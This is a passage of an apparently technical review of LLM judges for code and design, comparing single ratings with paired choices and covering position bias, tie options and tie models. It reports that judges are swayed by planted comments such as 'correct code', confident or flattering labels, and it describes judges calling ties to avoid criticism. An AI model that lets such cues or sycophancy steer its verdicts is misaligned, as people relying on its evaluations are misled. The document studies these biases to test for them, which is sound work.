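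The researchers chose the cases in their appendix to illustrate both outcomes, and in one of them paired comparisons did worse than single ratings. The task was to find the largest number that appears in exactly one stretch of a list. All 16 programs were rated 10 out of 10, although only one was correct. The single-rating procedure picked the first program, which happened to be correct. The paired comparisons ranked that program last, and their winner counted every appearance of a number instead of every stretch containing it. Singh and colleagues suggest that when programs look alike, comparisons can turn small differences in style into a ranking unrelated to correctness.

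The single ratings contained no information, and the paired comparisons contained misleading information. But a test that counted only whether each method found a correct program would record this as a success for single ratings. Forcing a choice on a pair that the judge can't tell apart is risky because the judge will still answer, and its answers may not be random.

The improvement is smaller on realistic maintenance work. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 bug reports from open-source Python projects, then tried to choose the best one for each bug. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by single ratings fixed 28.3%, and choosing by comparison fixed 33.3%. In one case where comparison succeeded, the bug affected both movable legends and movable annotations in a plotting library. The patch chosen by single rating fixed only the legends. The patch chosen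 by comparison fixed the class that both inherit from, which most developers would also call the better design. In another case, the judge preferred an elaborate patch over a correct one of a few lines, though the elaborate patch changed two files and broke something else.

### What developers prefer

For design, agreement with developers may matter more than passing tests. *CriterAlign* compares the two formats on 3,785 pairs of programs, many of them web pages, games and diagrams. People had recorded which result in each pair they preferred, or that neither was better. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, first wrote a list of criteria for each task. In one procedure, it checked each program on its own against each criterion, and the program with the higher weighted total won. In the other, it compared the two programs on each criterion, and a final step combined the verdicts.

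| Procedure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Separate judgements on each criterion | 55.0% |
| One overall comparison, no list of criteria | 60.4% |
| Comparison on each criterion | 61.8% |
| Comparison on each criterion, with further refinements | 66.3% |

A judge that always chose the first program would have agreed with people 45% of the time. Listing criteria did not help when the judge applied them to one program at a time, and helped only slightly when it compared the programs directly. Most of the difference between 55.0% and 61.8% therefore seems to come from the comparison. The two procedures also combined their verdicts differently, but that doesn't explain the gap, because agreement was 51.2% or 53.3%, depending on the prompt wording, when the separate judgements went to a final comparison step instead of a weighted total.

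These figures don't include a result for tied pairs alone. A yes-or-no answer is also about as compressed as a scale can get. Two programs with readable output both get a "yes", even if one is much more readable, so rating each program separately on a finer scale might have worked better.

One example in *CriterAlign* gives reason for caution about what a correct choice proves. The task was to write a program that prints Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Program A won the overall comparison for its simplicity, but program B won the comparison by criteria, mainly for its coloured output and consistent treatment of the edges.

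Program B is better because Program A gets three of the eight cases in its rule wrong. Program A prints a single mark that moves one step to the right on each line, instead of the intricate triangle that Rule 30 is known for. None of the published reasons for either verdict mentions this. Using the criteria, the judge chose the right program without identifying the flaw that should have decided the matter. Choosing correctly for the wrong reason is less likely with a matched pair, because there are fewer wrong reasons available.

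### Results that favour single ratings

Comparison does not always win. Landesberg also ran an audit in which the judge had to find the best of four chat answers instead of the better of two. With single ratings, the judge scored each answer once. With comparisons, it judged all six possible pairs, or four of the six in a version meant to use about as much text as the single ratings. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over random choice each method achieved:

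| Judge | Prompts | Single ratings | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Single ratings did better than the six comparisons for both judges and needed less than half as much text. The change from two answers to four can't explain this. Each answer appeared in three comparisons, so if the judge was right about most pairs, its occasional errors should have partly cancelled out.

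The samples are small, however, and two of the results are odd. GPT-5's single ratings achieved 79.8% here but only 21.0% on the full set of 5,000 prompts, so these 40 prompts can't be typical. Four comparisons also did slightly better than six for both judges, although more comparisons should help if they are informative. Chance could explain that, or a consistent bias in the judge's choices, which further comparisons would reinforce.

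A larger analysis by Landesberg points in the opposite direction. On 3,741 prompts with four answers each, paired verdicts achieved 51.3% of the possible improvement and single ratings 20.7%. But almost none of the prompts had a complete set of six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. Together, the best-of-four results neither confirm nor overturn the finding for pairs, and a judge that does well on pairs may not also pick the best of several designs.

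Comparison also did badly in a study of software engineering tasks. For *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected three models' responses to 50 tasks each in code translation, code generation and code summarisation, and scored all 450 responses by hand. Single ratings from the best automatic judges had a correlation with the human scores of 0.81 for translation and 0.69 for generation, which the researchers consider close to human performance. When the judges had to pick the better of two responses or declare a tie, they were inaccurate and inconsistent, and even the best of them often changed their verdict when the order of the responses was swapped.

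This is a counterexample to the idea that comparing is always easier than rating, but the two results come from different kinds of test. A judge can raise its correlation over 150 responses by recognising that most answers to a hard task are poor, even if it can't rank the three answers to any one task. A comparison tests only whether it can rank answers to the same task. A judge with limited ability to tell those answers apart can therefore produce good correlations and weak comparisons. Similarly, GPT-5's chat scores tracked the reference scores better across prompts than within them.

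Allowing ties also makes the comparison harder to get right, because a judge can choose a winner when the people saw none or declare a tie when they saw a small difference. A low accuracy on that task therefore isn't directly comparable with the 75% that Qwen3-32B reached with only two possible answers. Because different models wrote the responses, each pair also differed in many ways, some favouring one response and some the other.

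### Testing the same idea on design

None of these comparisons used pairs that differ only in design. The closest ones test whether code passes its tests, which program people like better, or how well a reply uses a conversation. They make it likely that a capable judge can tell apart some of the designs it rates equally, but they don't show how often it can do so when the designs differ in coupling or cohesion.

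Parts of the necessary experiment already exist. In NoFunEval, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues mention, models select the better of two pieces of code for a named quality such as maintainability. Single ratings of the same code would complete the experiment. Simões and Venson's readability study has single ratings, many of which didn't change after an edit, but lacks the paired choices.

A forced choice on those unchanged cases would take little work, and the predictions differ for the study's three kinds of edit. In 12 cases, a model's score didn't change after the researchers renamed things after vegetables. A judge that reads the code should choose the original in almost all of these, which would show that it can detect an obvious flaw its scores didn't reflect. In the 78 cases that didn't change after the code smells were fixed, choosing the fixed code about 50% of the time would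 support the view that there was little to notice, while a clear preference for it would suggest compression. The three classes without smells would serve as control pairs because their two versions are identical. The 59 unchanged cases after comment removal are the hardest to predict, because some of the comments were poor and a judge could reasonably prefer the code without them. The tester would need experts' labels to count those choices as right or wrong.

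## Checking that the choice follows the design and not order, chance or style

A judge that has to name a winner will name one even if the two versions are identical, so its choice alone doesn't show that it saw a difference in quality. It may have guessed, favoured a position, or responded to a comment or a variable name. If every pair appears in both orders, guessing and always picking the first version both give an accuracy of about 50%. A preference for a surface feature can give anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often the better version has that feature. An accuracy of 50% could therefore come from any of the three, while 75% over enough pairs rules out pure guessing and a pure position habit but not a preference for a style.

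### Winners without a gap in the scores

Yagubyan makes the case against forced choice most directly. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, in random order, and also rated each answer 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict / number of trials)

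The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judges could also declare a tie, so the choice wasn't strictly forced. On the three coding questions, the judges flipped 39% and 22% of the time.

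The two answers to a question differed in mean rating by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so Yagubyan concludes that forced choice "amplifies non-existent quality differences".

At least some of the differences between the paired answers were probably real but small. The significance test behind the claim that there were none checked only whether one model's answers scored higher overall across the 29 questions. If each model had written the better answer about half the time, the test would have found nothing even if the individual gaps were real. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 ratings has a standard error of about 0.12. Noise alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.10 points, which is less than the average gap for either judge.

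The differences in ratings may also have been small because of compression. With mean ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, a better answer had less than a point left to gain. The two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 questions, more often than random choices would usually agree. They could have agreed because those answers were better, or because two models from the same company share a taste. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include answers already known to be better.

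Landesberg's chat data suggest that each explanation is right for some pairs. When GPT-5 had scored two responses equally, it usually chose correctly between them if their reference scores differed, but it also named a winner in most cases where the reference scores were equal.

A judge whose choices sometimes flip can still discriminate between two specimens. In Thurstone's model, an observer who prefers the better one 76% of the time has a flip rate of 24%. A low flip rate also doesn't prove that a judge is reading carefully. When Yagubyan turned off the random sampling of words, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, although the judges had no new information about the answers.

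### Separating preference from position

GPT-4o-mini also appeared to favour the first answer, which won the majority of verdicts on 21 of the 29 questions. The result is hard to interpret because the paper uses "A" for both the first answer and the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Yagubyan acknowledges that the model may partly have been favouring its own answers. For GPT-4.1-mini, the count was 17 of 29, well within chance.

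An order swap can separate the two influences. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe a judge with a preference θ for one version over the other and a bias β towards the first position. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the judge picks version 1 divided by the chance that it picks version 2:

Version 1 first: ℓ₁ = 2θ + 2β

Version 1 second: ℓ₂ = 2θ − 2β

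Adding the two equations removes the bias and subtracting them removes the preference:

θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4 and β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4

Suppose a judge compares the separated order module with OrderManager 100 times in each order. It picks the separated version 90 times when that version comes first and 60 times when it comes second. The log-odds are ln(90/10) = 2.20 and ln(60/40) = 0.41, so θ is 0.65 and β is 0.45. Without position bias, the log-odds would be 2θ = 1.30, and the judge would choose the separated version 79% of the time.

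A tester who used only the first order would know that θ + β = 1.10, but not the value of either term. The same 90 wins could come from a judge with a strong preference for one design and no position bias, or from one that sees no difference between the designs and leans towards whichever version comes first. The tester can check the estimate of β by giving the judge two identical versions. In that case θ is zero, so the judge should pick the first one 71% of the time.

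This calculation needs more than one verdict in each order, either from repeats or from many pairs. It fails if one version wins every time, because the log-odds become infinite. A common fix is to add half a win to each version's count.

The model assumes that the bias is the same for every pair, which is only roughly true. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had judges choose between correct and incorrect programs from Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. On easy pairs, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right 63% of the time when the correct program came first and 51% when it came second. On hard pairs, the figures were 57% and 37%. Position mattered more when the correct program was harder to identify, so a bias estimated from obvious design flaws may be too low for subtle ones. A second small judge, Qwen3-4B, favoured the second position instead, so testers can't apply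 one model's correction to another.

### A judge that never changes its letter

Averaging over both orders removes position bias from the accuracy figure, but it can also hide that the judge ignored the content. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, posed each of 18 dilemmas about values to nine models 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. Because B stood for a different option in each order, the model's average preference was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model that finds the options evenly balanced. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter to keep the same option 93% of the time when the options swapped places.

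Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's most common letter is the same in both orders. For a model with no preference, this happens by chance on about 34% of items. With 20 answers in each order, such a model has an 82% chance of giving one letter more often than the other in a given order, and when it does so in both orders, the two letters match half the time (0.82 × 0.82 / 2 = 0.34). DeepSeek V4 Flash had the same most common letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11, both more than chance would explain.

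In these results, the models replied with only a letter. When the researchers accessed the models by another route and let them reason first, the share of locked items fell from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek and from 61% to 22% for Opus. The dilemmas have no right answers and none involved code, but the same arithmetic applies to any choice between two options.

For a test of design, this means looking at what happened to each pair, not just at the average. In these invented results, four judges each see 100 pairs in both orders:

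| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | First version both times | Second version both times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Always picks the first | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Follows an irrelevant feature | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Mostly follows the design | 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 80% |

The first three judges each reach 50% for a different reason. The judge that always picks the first version may tell the designs apart well if the tester lets it write an analysis before answering. The judge that follows an irrelevant feature picks the same design whichever order they appear in, so it would pass an order-swap test.

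### Consistent choices that follow the wrong cue

Zhao and colleagues also added a short note to the prompt that described the two candidates without changing either program. The note always flattered, or seemed to flatter, the first one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the code generation pairs:

| Description of the first program | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second | Average | Same verdict when asked again |
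|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 53% | 59% |
| A refined revision | 87% | 17% | 52% | 77% |
| Confident in tone | 93% | 8% | 51% | 86% |
| Long and highly detailed | 30% | 72% | 51% | 66% |

The judge's verdicts became much more consistent as they depended more on the note and less on the code. A tester who checked only whether repeated verdicts agreed would choose the prompt that mentions a confident tone, which is the least informative of the four. The "refined revision" result shows why the labels in a forced choice need to be neutral. This judge was barely better than guessing to begin with, so its verdicts had little besides the label to depend on.

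The notes also changed a stronger GPT model's accuracy on code generation, which rose from 80% to 89% with the confident-tone note and fell to 70% with the note about length. But to save money, the researchers tested this model only with the correct program first, so the rise may just mean that it chose the first program more often.

The order swap exposed these notes because they stayed with the first position when the programs changed places. A comment inside a program moves with that program, so the judge can prefer the commented program in both orders.

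*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* measures the effect of such features on single programs, which judges had to classify as correct or incorrect. The researchers took 200 correct and 200 incorrect contest solutions in each of five languages and made changes that don't affect what the code does. For GPT-4o and Python, the results were:

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
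|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

The "correct code" comment made the judge more lenient towards good and bad programs alike, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two points. The largest drop was 26.7 points, in the acceptance of correct Java programs with misleading comments. Asking another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases before judging reduced the effects somewhat but didn't remove them.

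Random names made GPT-4o slightly more willing to call a program correct here, whereas confusing names lowered almost every score in Simões and Venson's readability experiment. The same feature can bias a judge in opposite directions depending on the question, so a tester should check for surface effects with the prompt from the main test.

Unused functions are a design flaw as well as a surface feature. When each program contained eight unused functions, Gemini accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and rejected 47% of the incorrect ones, down from 64%. A judge that mixes correctness with design might therefore reward code for being cluttered.

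### Whether comparison amplifies surface cues

Some researchers argue that showing two answers together makes a judge more sensitive to such features. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared single ratings with forced choices on 319 pairs of text answers from a benchmark in which the worse answer looks attractive but doesn't follow the instruction. One instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The worse answer lists nine applications, and the better one describes a single robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two and chose the list for its breadth.

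The same paper also contains the main reply. On 358 ordinary pairs of chat answers, the forced choice did better for every judge:

| Judge | Misleading pairs, single ratings | Misleading pairs, forced choice | Ordinary pairs, single ratings | Ordinary pairs, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 89% | 96% |
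| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 90% | 94% |

The disadvantage on misleading pairs shrinks from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for GPT-4o. The ratings here were probability-weighted averages, so ties don't explain the results.

Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that accompanied wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose but gave that flaw too little weight. A wrong choice therefore doesn't prove that a judge overlooked the difference.

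Their remedy is to have the judge review each answer separately, then choose using both reviews. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%, but barely changed GPT-4o's. A tester could run both this procedure and direct comparison on the same design pairs. If the verdicts often differ, some visible feature may be influencing the direct comparison too much.

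In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) make a similar case with four Llama and Qwen models. They recorded which of two chat answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The preference reversed in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them separately. These reversals can't be counted as errors, because the answers had no objective ranking and rewriting could have improved some of them.

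Their other experiment comes closer to a control pair. Both answers followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and differed only in style. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the instructions. When they rated each answer separately, they gave the two equal ratings in 85% to 93% of cases. In the paired format, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt explicitly offered that option.

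Equal ratings are the right result for these pairs, but a judge that gives everything a 7 would also produce them. Compression makes single ratings look robust because a score that hardly responds to quality hardly responds to style either. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this by also testing answers that broke one, two or three of the instructions. The ratings from the two larger judges ranked the compliant answer higher about as often whether or not the worse one sounded assertive, so those ratings evidently responded to compliance. Pairwise comparisons became much less accurate when the worse answer sounded assertive, especially if it had broken only one or two instructions. However, a judge can check formatting instructions one by one, and it has no such list for coupling and cohesion.

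The judges in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* saw one program at a time and comments still misled them, which is also evidence against treating single ratings of code as the safe option. The evidence on comparison is mainly a reason to build matched pairs carefully. When two versions are alike in nearly everything, any remaining difference in comments or names stands out, but the tester can usually remove it.

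### The checks in order

The checks below start with the simplest explanation for why a design won and end with the one that is hardest to rule out. The figures in the third column are examples from 100 pairs.

| Check | Expected result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | Each position wins about half the time | The first version wins 71 times |
| Order swap | The same version wins in both orders | The same position wins in both orders on 60 pairs |
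| Repeats | One version wins most of the repeats of a pair | The wins on most pairs split almost evenly |
| Style-only pairs | Each style wins about half the time | The commented version wins 84 times |
| Reversed-style pairs | The better design wins in either style | The winner changes when the comments move |

With 100 identical pairs, the number of times an unbiased judge picks the first version will nearly always fall between 40 and 60. A moderate lean toward one position is tolerable because the order swap can correct for it. If the judge picks the same position almost every time, the tester should change the prompt, for instance by letting the judge reason before it answers, and start again.

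The number of repeats needed depends on the claim. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time. Three repeats were enough for 90% agreement and 11 for 95%, but the less stable questions took 15 to reach even 90%. A tester who wants to know which version a judge prefers in one particular pair needs that many repeats. For accuracy over a whole set, it is usually better to spend the budget on more pairs than on more repeats.

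To make a pair that differs only in style, the tester could copy version A of the `Checkout` class and add the comment "Clean, testable payment handling" to one copy. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, using factual answers with equal content. GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate answer, and always chose the one with more formatting. It penalised obvious padding, so the bias was towards the appearance of substance rather than length itself. The newest models in the study had much weaker preferences, although some estimates for them rest on only one to three sets of answers.

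Comparing two programs that differ only in style shows whether a judge has a style preference, but not whether that preference outweighs the design. Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary comparisons can't answer that question if each item appears in only one style. Suppose every well-designed program in a set has comments and no badly designed one does. A judge that values only design and a judge that values only comments could then make identical choices. In their experiments, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much quality and style each contributed to the choices. Voting over both orders didn't help either, because each answer keeps its style when its position changes.

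The solution is to present the same content in both styles. In a reversed-style pair, the flattering comment goes on version B, which creates its own gateway, while version A has none. If the preference for the design is q and the preference for the comment is c, both in log-odds, a judge without position bias behaves as follows:

Comment on the better version: ℓ₁ = q + c

Comment on the worse version: ℓ₂ = q − c

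q is half the sum of the two log-odds, and c is half the difference. If the better design wins 95% of the time when it has the comment and 40% when the worse design has it, q is 1.27 and c is 1.67. The judge would choose the better design 78% of the time if neither version had the comment, so it can detect the difference in coupling. But it would choose the commented version 84% of the time if the designs were the same, which is why the worse design usually wins when it has the comment. A tester who only put the comment on the better design would have reported an accuracy of 95%. The 84% should also match the result for the style-only pairs. If it doesn't, the comment's effect depends on the design, and q and c can't simply be added.

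Some features can't move from one version to the other because they are part of the edit. Version A needs a constructor parameter that version B lacks, so a judge that favors code with more parameters would pass every check so far. Saad and colleagues' edit that keeps the gateway parameter but ignores it controls for this, because both versions then have the parameter and only one uses it.

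## Letting the assistant call a tie

A tie option lets the judge report that it sees no difference between two designs. The prompt for the `Checkout` pair needs only a new ending: "Answer A, B or tie. Choose tie if neither version is easier to change and test." *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) includes a tie option when models pick the best of several solutions. Two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise.

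Allowing ties can also hide a difference between two versions, just as equal ratings do. Naming a better version means naming a worse one, so a tie is the easiest answer for an assistant that tends to avoid criticism.

Judges differ widely in how often they call ties. GPT-5 called ties in 3.9% of Landesberg's pairs of chat answers. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports set-ups in which a model called a tie in 63% to 74% of comparisons between arguments, where people had called one in 14% to 18%. Larger models called fewer ties.

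Results from Wang, Zhang and Choi give an idea of the cost in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, compared pairs of answers from RewardBench with and without a tie option, explaining its reasoning first:

| How the researchers read the verdict | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the judge wrote | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| All possible answers, weighted by probability | 74.2% | 73.2% |

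Every RewardBench pair has a winner, so a tie is never the right answer and counts as half correct. The comparison can therefore measure how much allowing ties lowers the score, but not any benefit of allowing them. The written verdicts lost 12 points and the weighted ones only one, which suggests that the judge's probabilities often still favored the better answer when its written verdict did not. Forcing a choice after a tie is a way to look for that preference without access to the probabilities.

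### What forced choices can't reveal

It might seem possible to work out the tie rate from forced choices alone. If a judge picks version A 70% of the time, perhaps it often sees no difference and guesses. Zhang and colleagues prove that the forced choices can't settle this. Let q be the share of forced choices that go to A, and u the share of ties the judge would have called if it could:

P(A) = (1 − u) · q

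P(tie) = u

P(B) = (1 − u) · (1 − q)

Any value of u from 0 up to, but not including, 1 produces the same forced choices. These three judges would all split 70 to 30:

| | A | Tie | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees a tie | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Sees a tie half the time | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| Usually sees a tie | 14% | 80% | 6% |

Repeating the question doesn't help, because all three judges would keep splitting 70 to 30.

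The proof assumes that forcing a choice splits the ties in proportion to the other two answers. Zhang and colleagues also consider a judge that picks A with a fixed probability a whenever it sees a tie:

share of forced choices for A = P(A) + a · P(tie)

If the judge breaks ties with a fair coin, a is 0.5. A share of 70% could then come from a judge with no ties, from one that would answer 50% A, 40% tie and 10% B, or from one that would answer 40% A, 60% tie and never B. The earlier formula, d = 2 × accuracy − 1, assumes the last judge, one that recognises the better version in 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest. The formula therefore gives the highest tie rate that fits coin-toss guessing, and the true rate may be much lower.

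Zhang and colleagues also simulated 1,000 comparisons with known tie rates. The estimated tie rate converged on the true one when the simulated raters could call ties, but it was still about ten percentage points too low at the end of the simulation when every tie was turned into a random A or B.

A tie option is necessary for measuring ties, but it only measures how often the judge calls one. That rate depends on how large a difference must be before the judge reports it, and the prompt can change that threshold.

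### Two models of a tie

*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) says a tie may occur either because the items don't differ in quality or because the judge can't detect the difference. Two standard models estimate how often ties will occur. Both extend the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a positive number called its strength. An item's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths, so an item with strength 2 beats an item with strength 1 two thirds of the time.

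Roger Davidson's model of 1970 adds a term for ties. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* writes it in this form, where a and b are the strengths and ν (nu) is the tendency to call ties:

P(A) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

With strengths of 2 and 1 and ν = 1, the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1.414 = 4.414. A wins 45% of the time, B wins 23%, and 32% of comparisons are ties. Comparing papers requires checking the formula, because *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts an extra factor of 2 in the tie term, which would give 49% ties for the same numbers.

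Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 uses a threshold instead. As Chen and colleagues explain, the judge forms an impression of the difference and calls a tie if the impression falls below the threshold:

P(A) = a / (a + νb)

P(B) = b / (b + νa)

The remaining comparisons are ties. Here ν is 1 if there is no threshold and grows as the threshold rises. With ν = 1 in Davidson's model and ν = 2 in Rao and Kupper's, both predict ties in a third of comparisons between equal items, but they diverge as the strengths move apart:

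| Strengths | Davidson: A / tie / B | Rao and Kupper: A / tie / B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 2 and 1 | 45% / 32% / 23% | 50% / 30% / 20% |
| 10 and 1 | 71% / 22% / 7% | 83% / 12% / 5% |

For a test of design, the important difference is what happens to the ties when the judge has to choose. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) points out that Davidson's model follows a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Under this rule, the odds between A and B don't depend on whether a third answer is available. Removing the tie option turns 45 to 23 into 67 to 33, so the ties split two to one like the other answers. Zhang and colleagues assume this in their first proof.

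In the threshold model, forcing a choice removes the threshold, so the judge picks whichever version made the stronger impression, however slight the difference. A again wins 67% of the time, but it had won 50% when ties were allowed, so it gains about 17 of the 30 percentage points that were ties and B gains 13. If A is the better version, the judge is right on 71% of the comparisons where it picked a winner with ties allowed, and on only 56% of those it had called a tie.

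A judge could also break ties by picking whichever version came first. If each pair were shown in both orders, those ties would split evenly between A and B. A judge that answered 14% A, 80% tie and 6% B would then choose A 54% of the time when forced, not 70%.

A tester can find out which assumption fits by asking about one pair many times in each format and comparing the ratio of A's wins to B's. If the ratio is the same with and without the tie option, the proportional split is reasonable. If A's lead is smaller in the forced choice, the ties split more evenly. Neither model is a safe default. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted its data clearly worse than simple rules such as counting a tie as half a win for each side. The tester should therefore report the number of ties next to any figure that comes from a model.

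### How strict prompts turn differences into ties

An obvious remedy for judges that prefer code with a flattering comment is to tell them to ignore such features and call a tie if nothing else differs. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested what else this instruction does. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, contains pairs of text answers, not code. In each pair, one answer is plain and the other has citations, source labels or similar signs of evidence. The judge can choose A, B or a tie.

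The pairs come in three main kinds:

- Equivalent pairs have the same content, and only the citations differ. A tie is correct.
- Borderline pairs give the same final answer and the same main evidence, but the plain answer is slightly more specific.
- Moderate pairs give the same correct final answer, but the answer with citations leaves out or weakens a step in the reasoning.

In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and include evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer includes the evidence that links the Mascogos to the Black Seminoles.

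Two people labelled the 100 borderline and 100 moderate pairs without knowing which answer was meant to be better. Both preferred the plain answer in 91 of the moderate pairs but only one of the borderline pairs. At least one of them called a tie in 96 of the borderline pairs. They also checked 200 naturally varied pairs that were supposed to be equivalent, and agreed that 183 were.

The researchers then tried five prompts of increasing strictness:

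1. The plain prompt asks for the better answer overall, or a tie if the two are equally good.
2. The warning prompt adds that an answer isn't better merely because it looks well sourced.
3. The ignore-display prompt tells the judge to disregard citations, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information.
4. The correctness-first prompt says to judge correctness, then use complete support or specific reasoning to separate equally correct answers.
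5. The tie-required prompt says to call a tie whenever both final answers are correct, even if one has more detailed reasoning.

The table gives the share of verdicts on the moderate pairs that were ties, over both orders:

| Judge | Plain | Warning | Ignore display | Correctness first | Tie required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
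| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

The worse answer never won more than 2% of the time, so nearly all of these ties replaced correct choices.

The last column has the most dramatic results but is the least informative. Its prompt included an instruction to ignore exactly the kind of difference these pairs contain, and most of the judges followed it. Zhao, Wang and Chen call this prompt a stress test and don't recommend using it. The correctness-first column is more worrying, because its prompt explicitly allows more complete reasoning to decide the verdict. Claude still called a tie in more than a quarter of its verdicts, and Gemma in more than half.

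Claude's ties barely matched the human ones. The annotators called a tie on nine of the moderate pairs. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude called a tie on 42, including only about five of those nine. Placing 42 ties at random would have matched about four. Ties made up 57 of Claude's 200 verdicts, so if the 42 includes every pair that Claude tied in either order, then 27 of them got a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

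The effect also depends on the material. In a smaller set of 50 questions about company finances, the worse answer skipped a step in a calculation. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time on this set, compared with 71.5% on the original moderate pairs. DeepSeek chose the better answer on only 46% of the finance questions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning made little difference to Claude's results. A version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced a tie every time.

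A similar clause would ruin a test of design, because the two versions in a matched pair are built to behave alike. A prompt that says to prefer a version only if it is more correct should produce a tie on every pair. Vaguer instructions to ignore "style" or "structure" are also risky, because a judge could take those words to include coupling. It is safer to list what to ignore, such as comments, formatting and length, and then say what still counts, such as whether a test can give the class a fake gateway.

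### Three kinds of tie

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations in 86% of the equivalent pairs from the main set, Claude in 51% and DeepSeek in 47%, although all three could have called a tie. With the strict prompt, all three called a tie every time, as intended.

A judge that can call a tie won't necessarily do so when it should. Claude and DeepSeek called a tie every time the two answers were identical, but when only the citations differed, they preferred the decorated answer about half the time. A test of code therefore needs pairs that differ only in style as well as identical pairs.

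With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer in 50.5% of the borderline pairs and called a tie in 32%. With the warning prompt, it never chose the worse answer and called a tie in 78.5%. The ignore-display prompt raised ties to 99.5%. The annotators also mostly saw a tie in these pairs, so the tie verdicts are reasonable.

Zhao, Wang and Chen use these results to distinguish a correct tie on an equivalent pair, a justified tie on a borderline pair and a tie that loses information on a moderate pair. The judge gives the same reply in all three cases, so the tester can distinguish them only by the label given to each pair in advance. Because an overall tie rate of 40% could reflect excellent or terrible judging, the tester should report a separate rate for each kind of pair.

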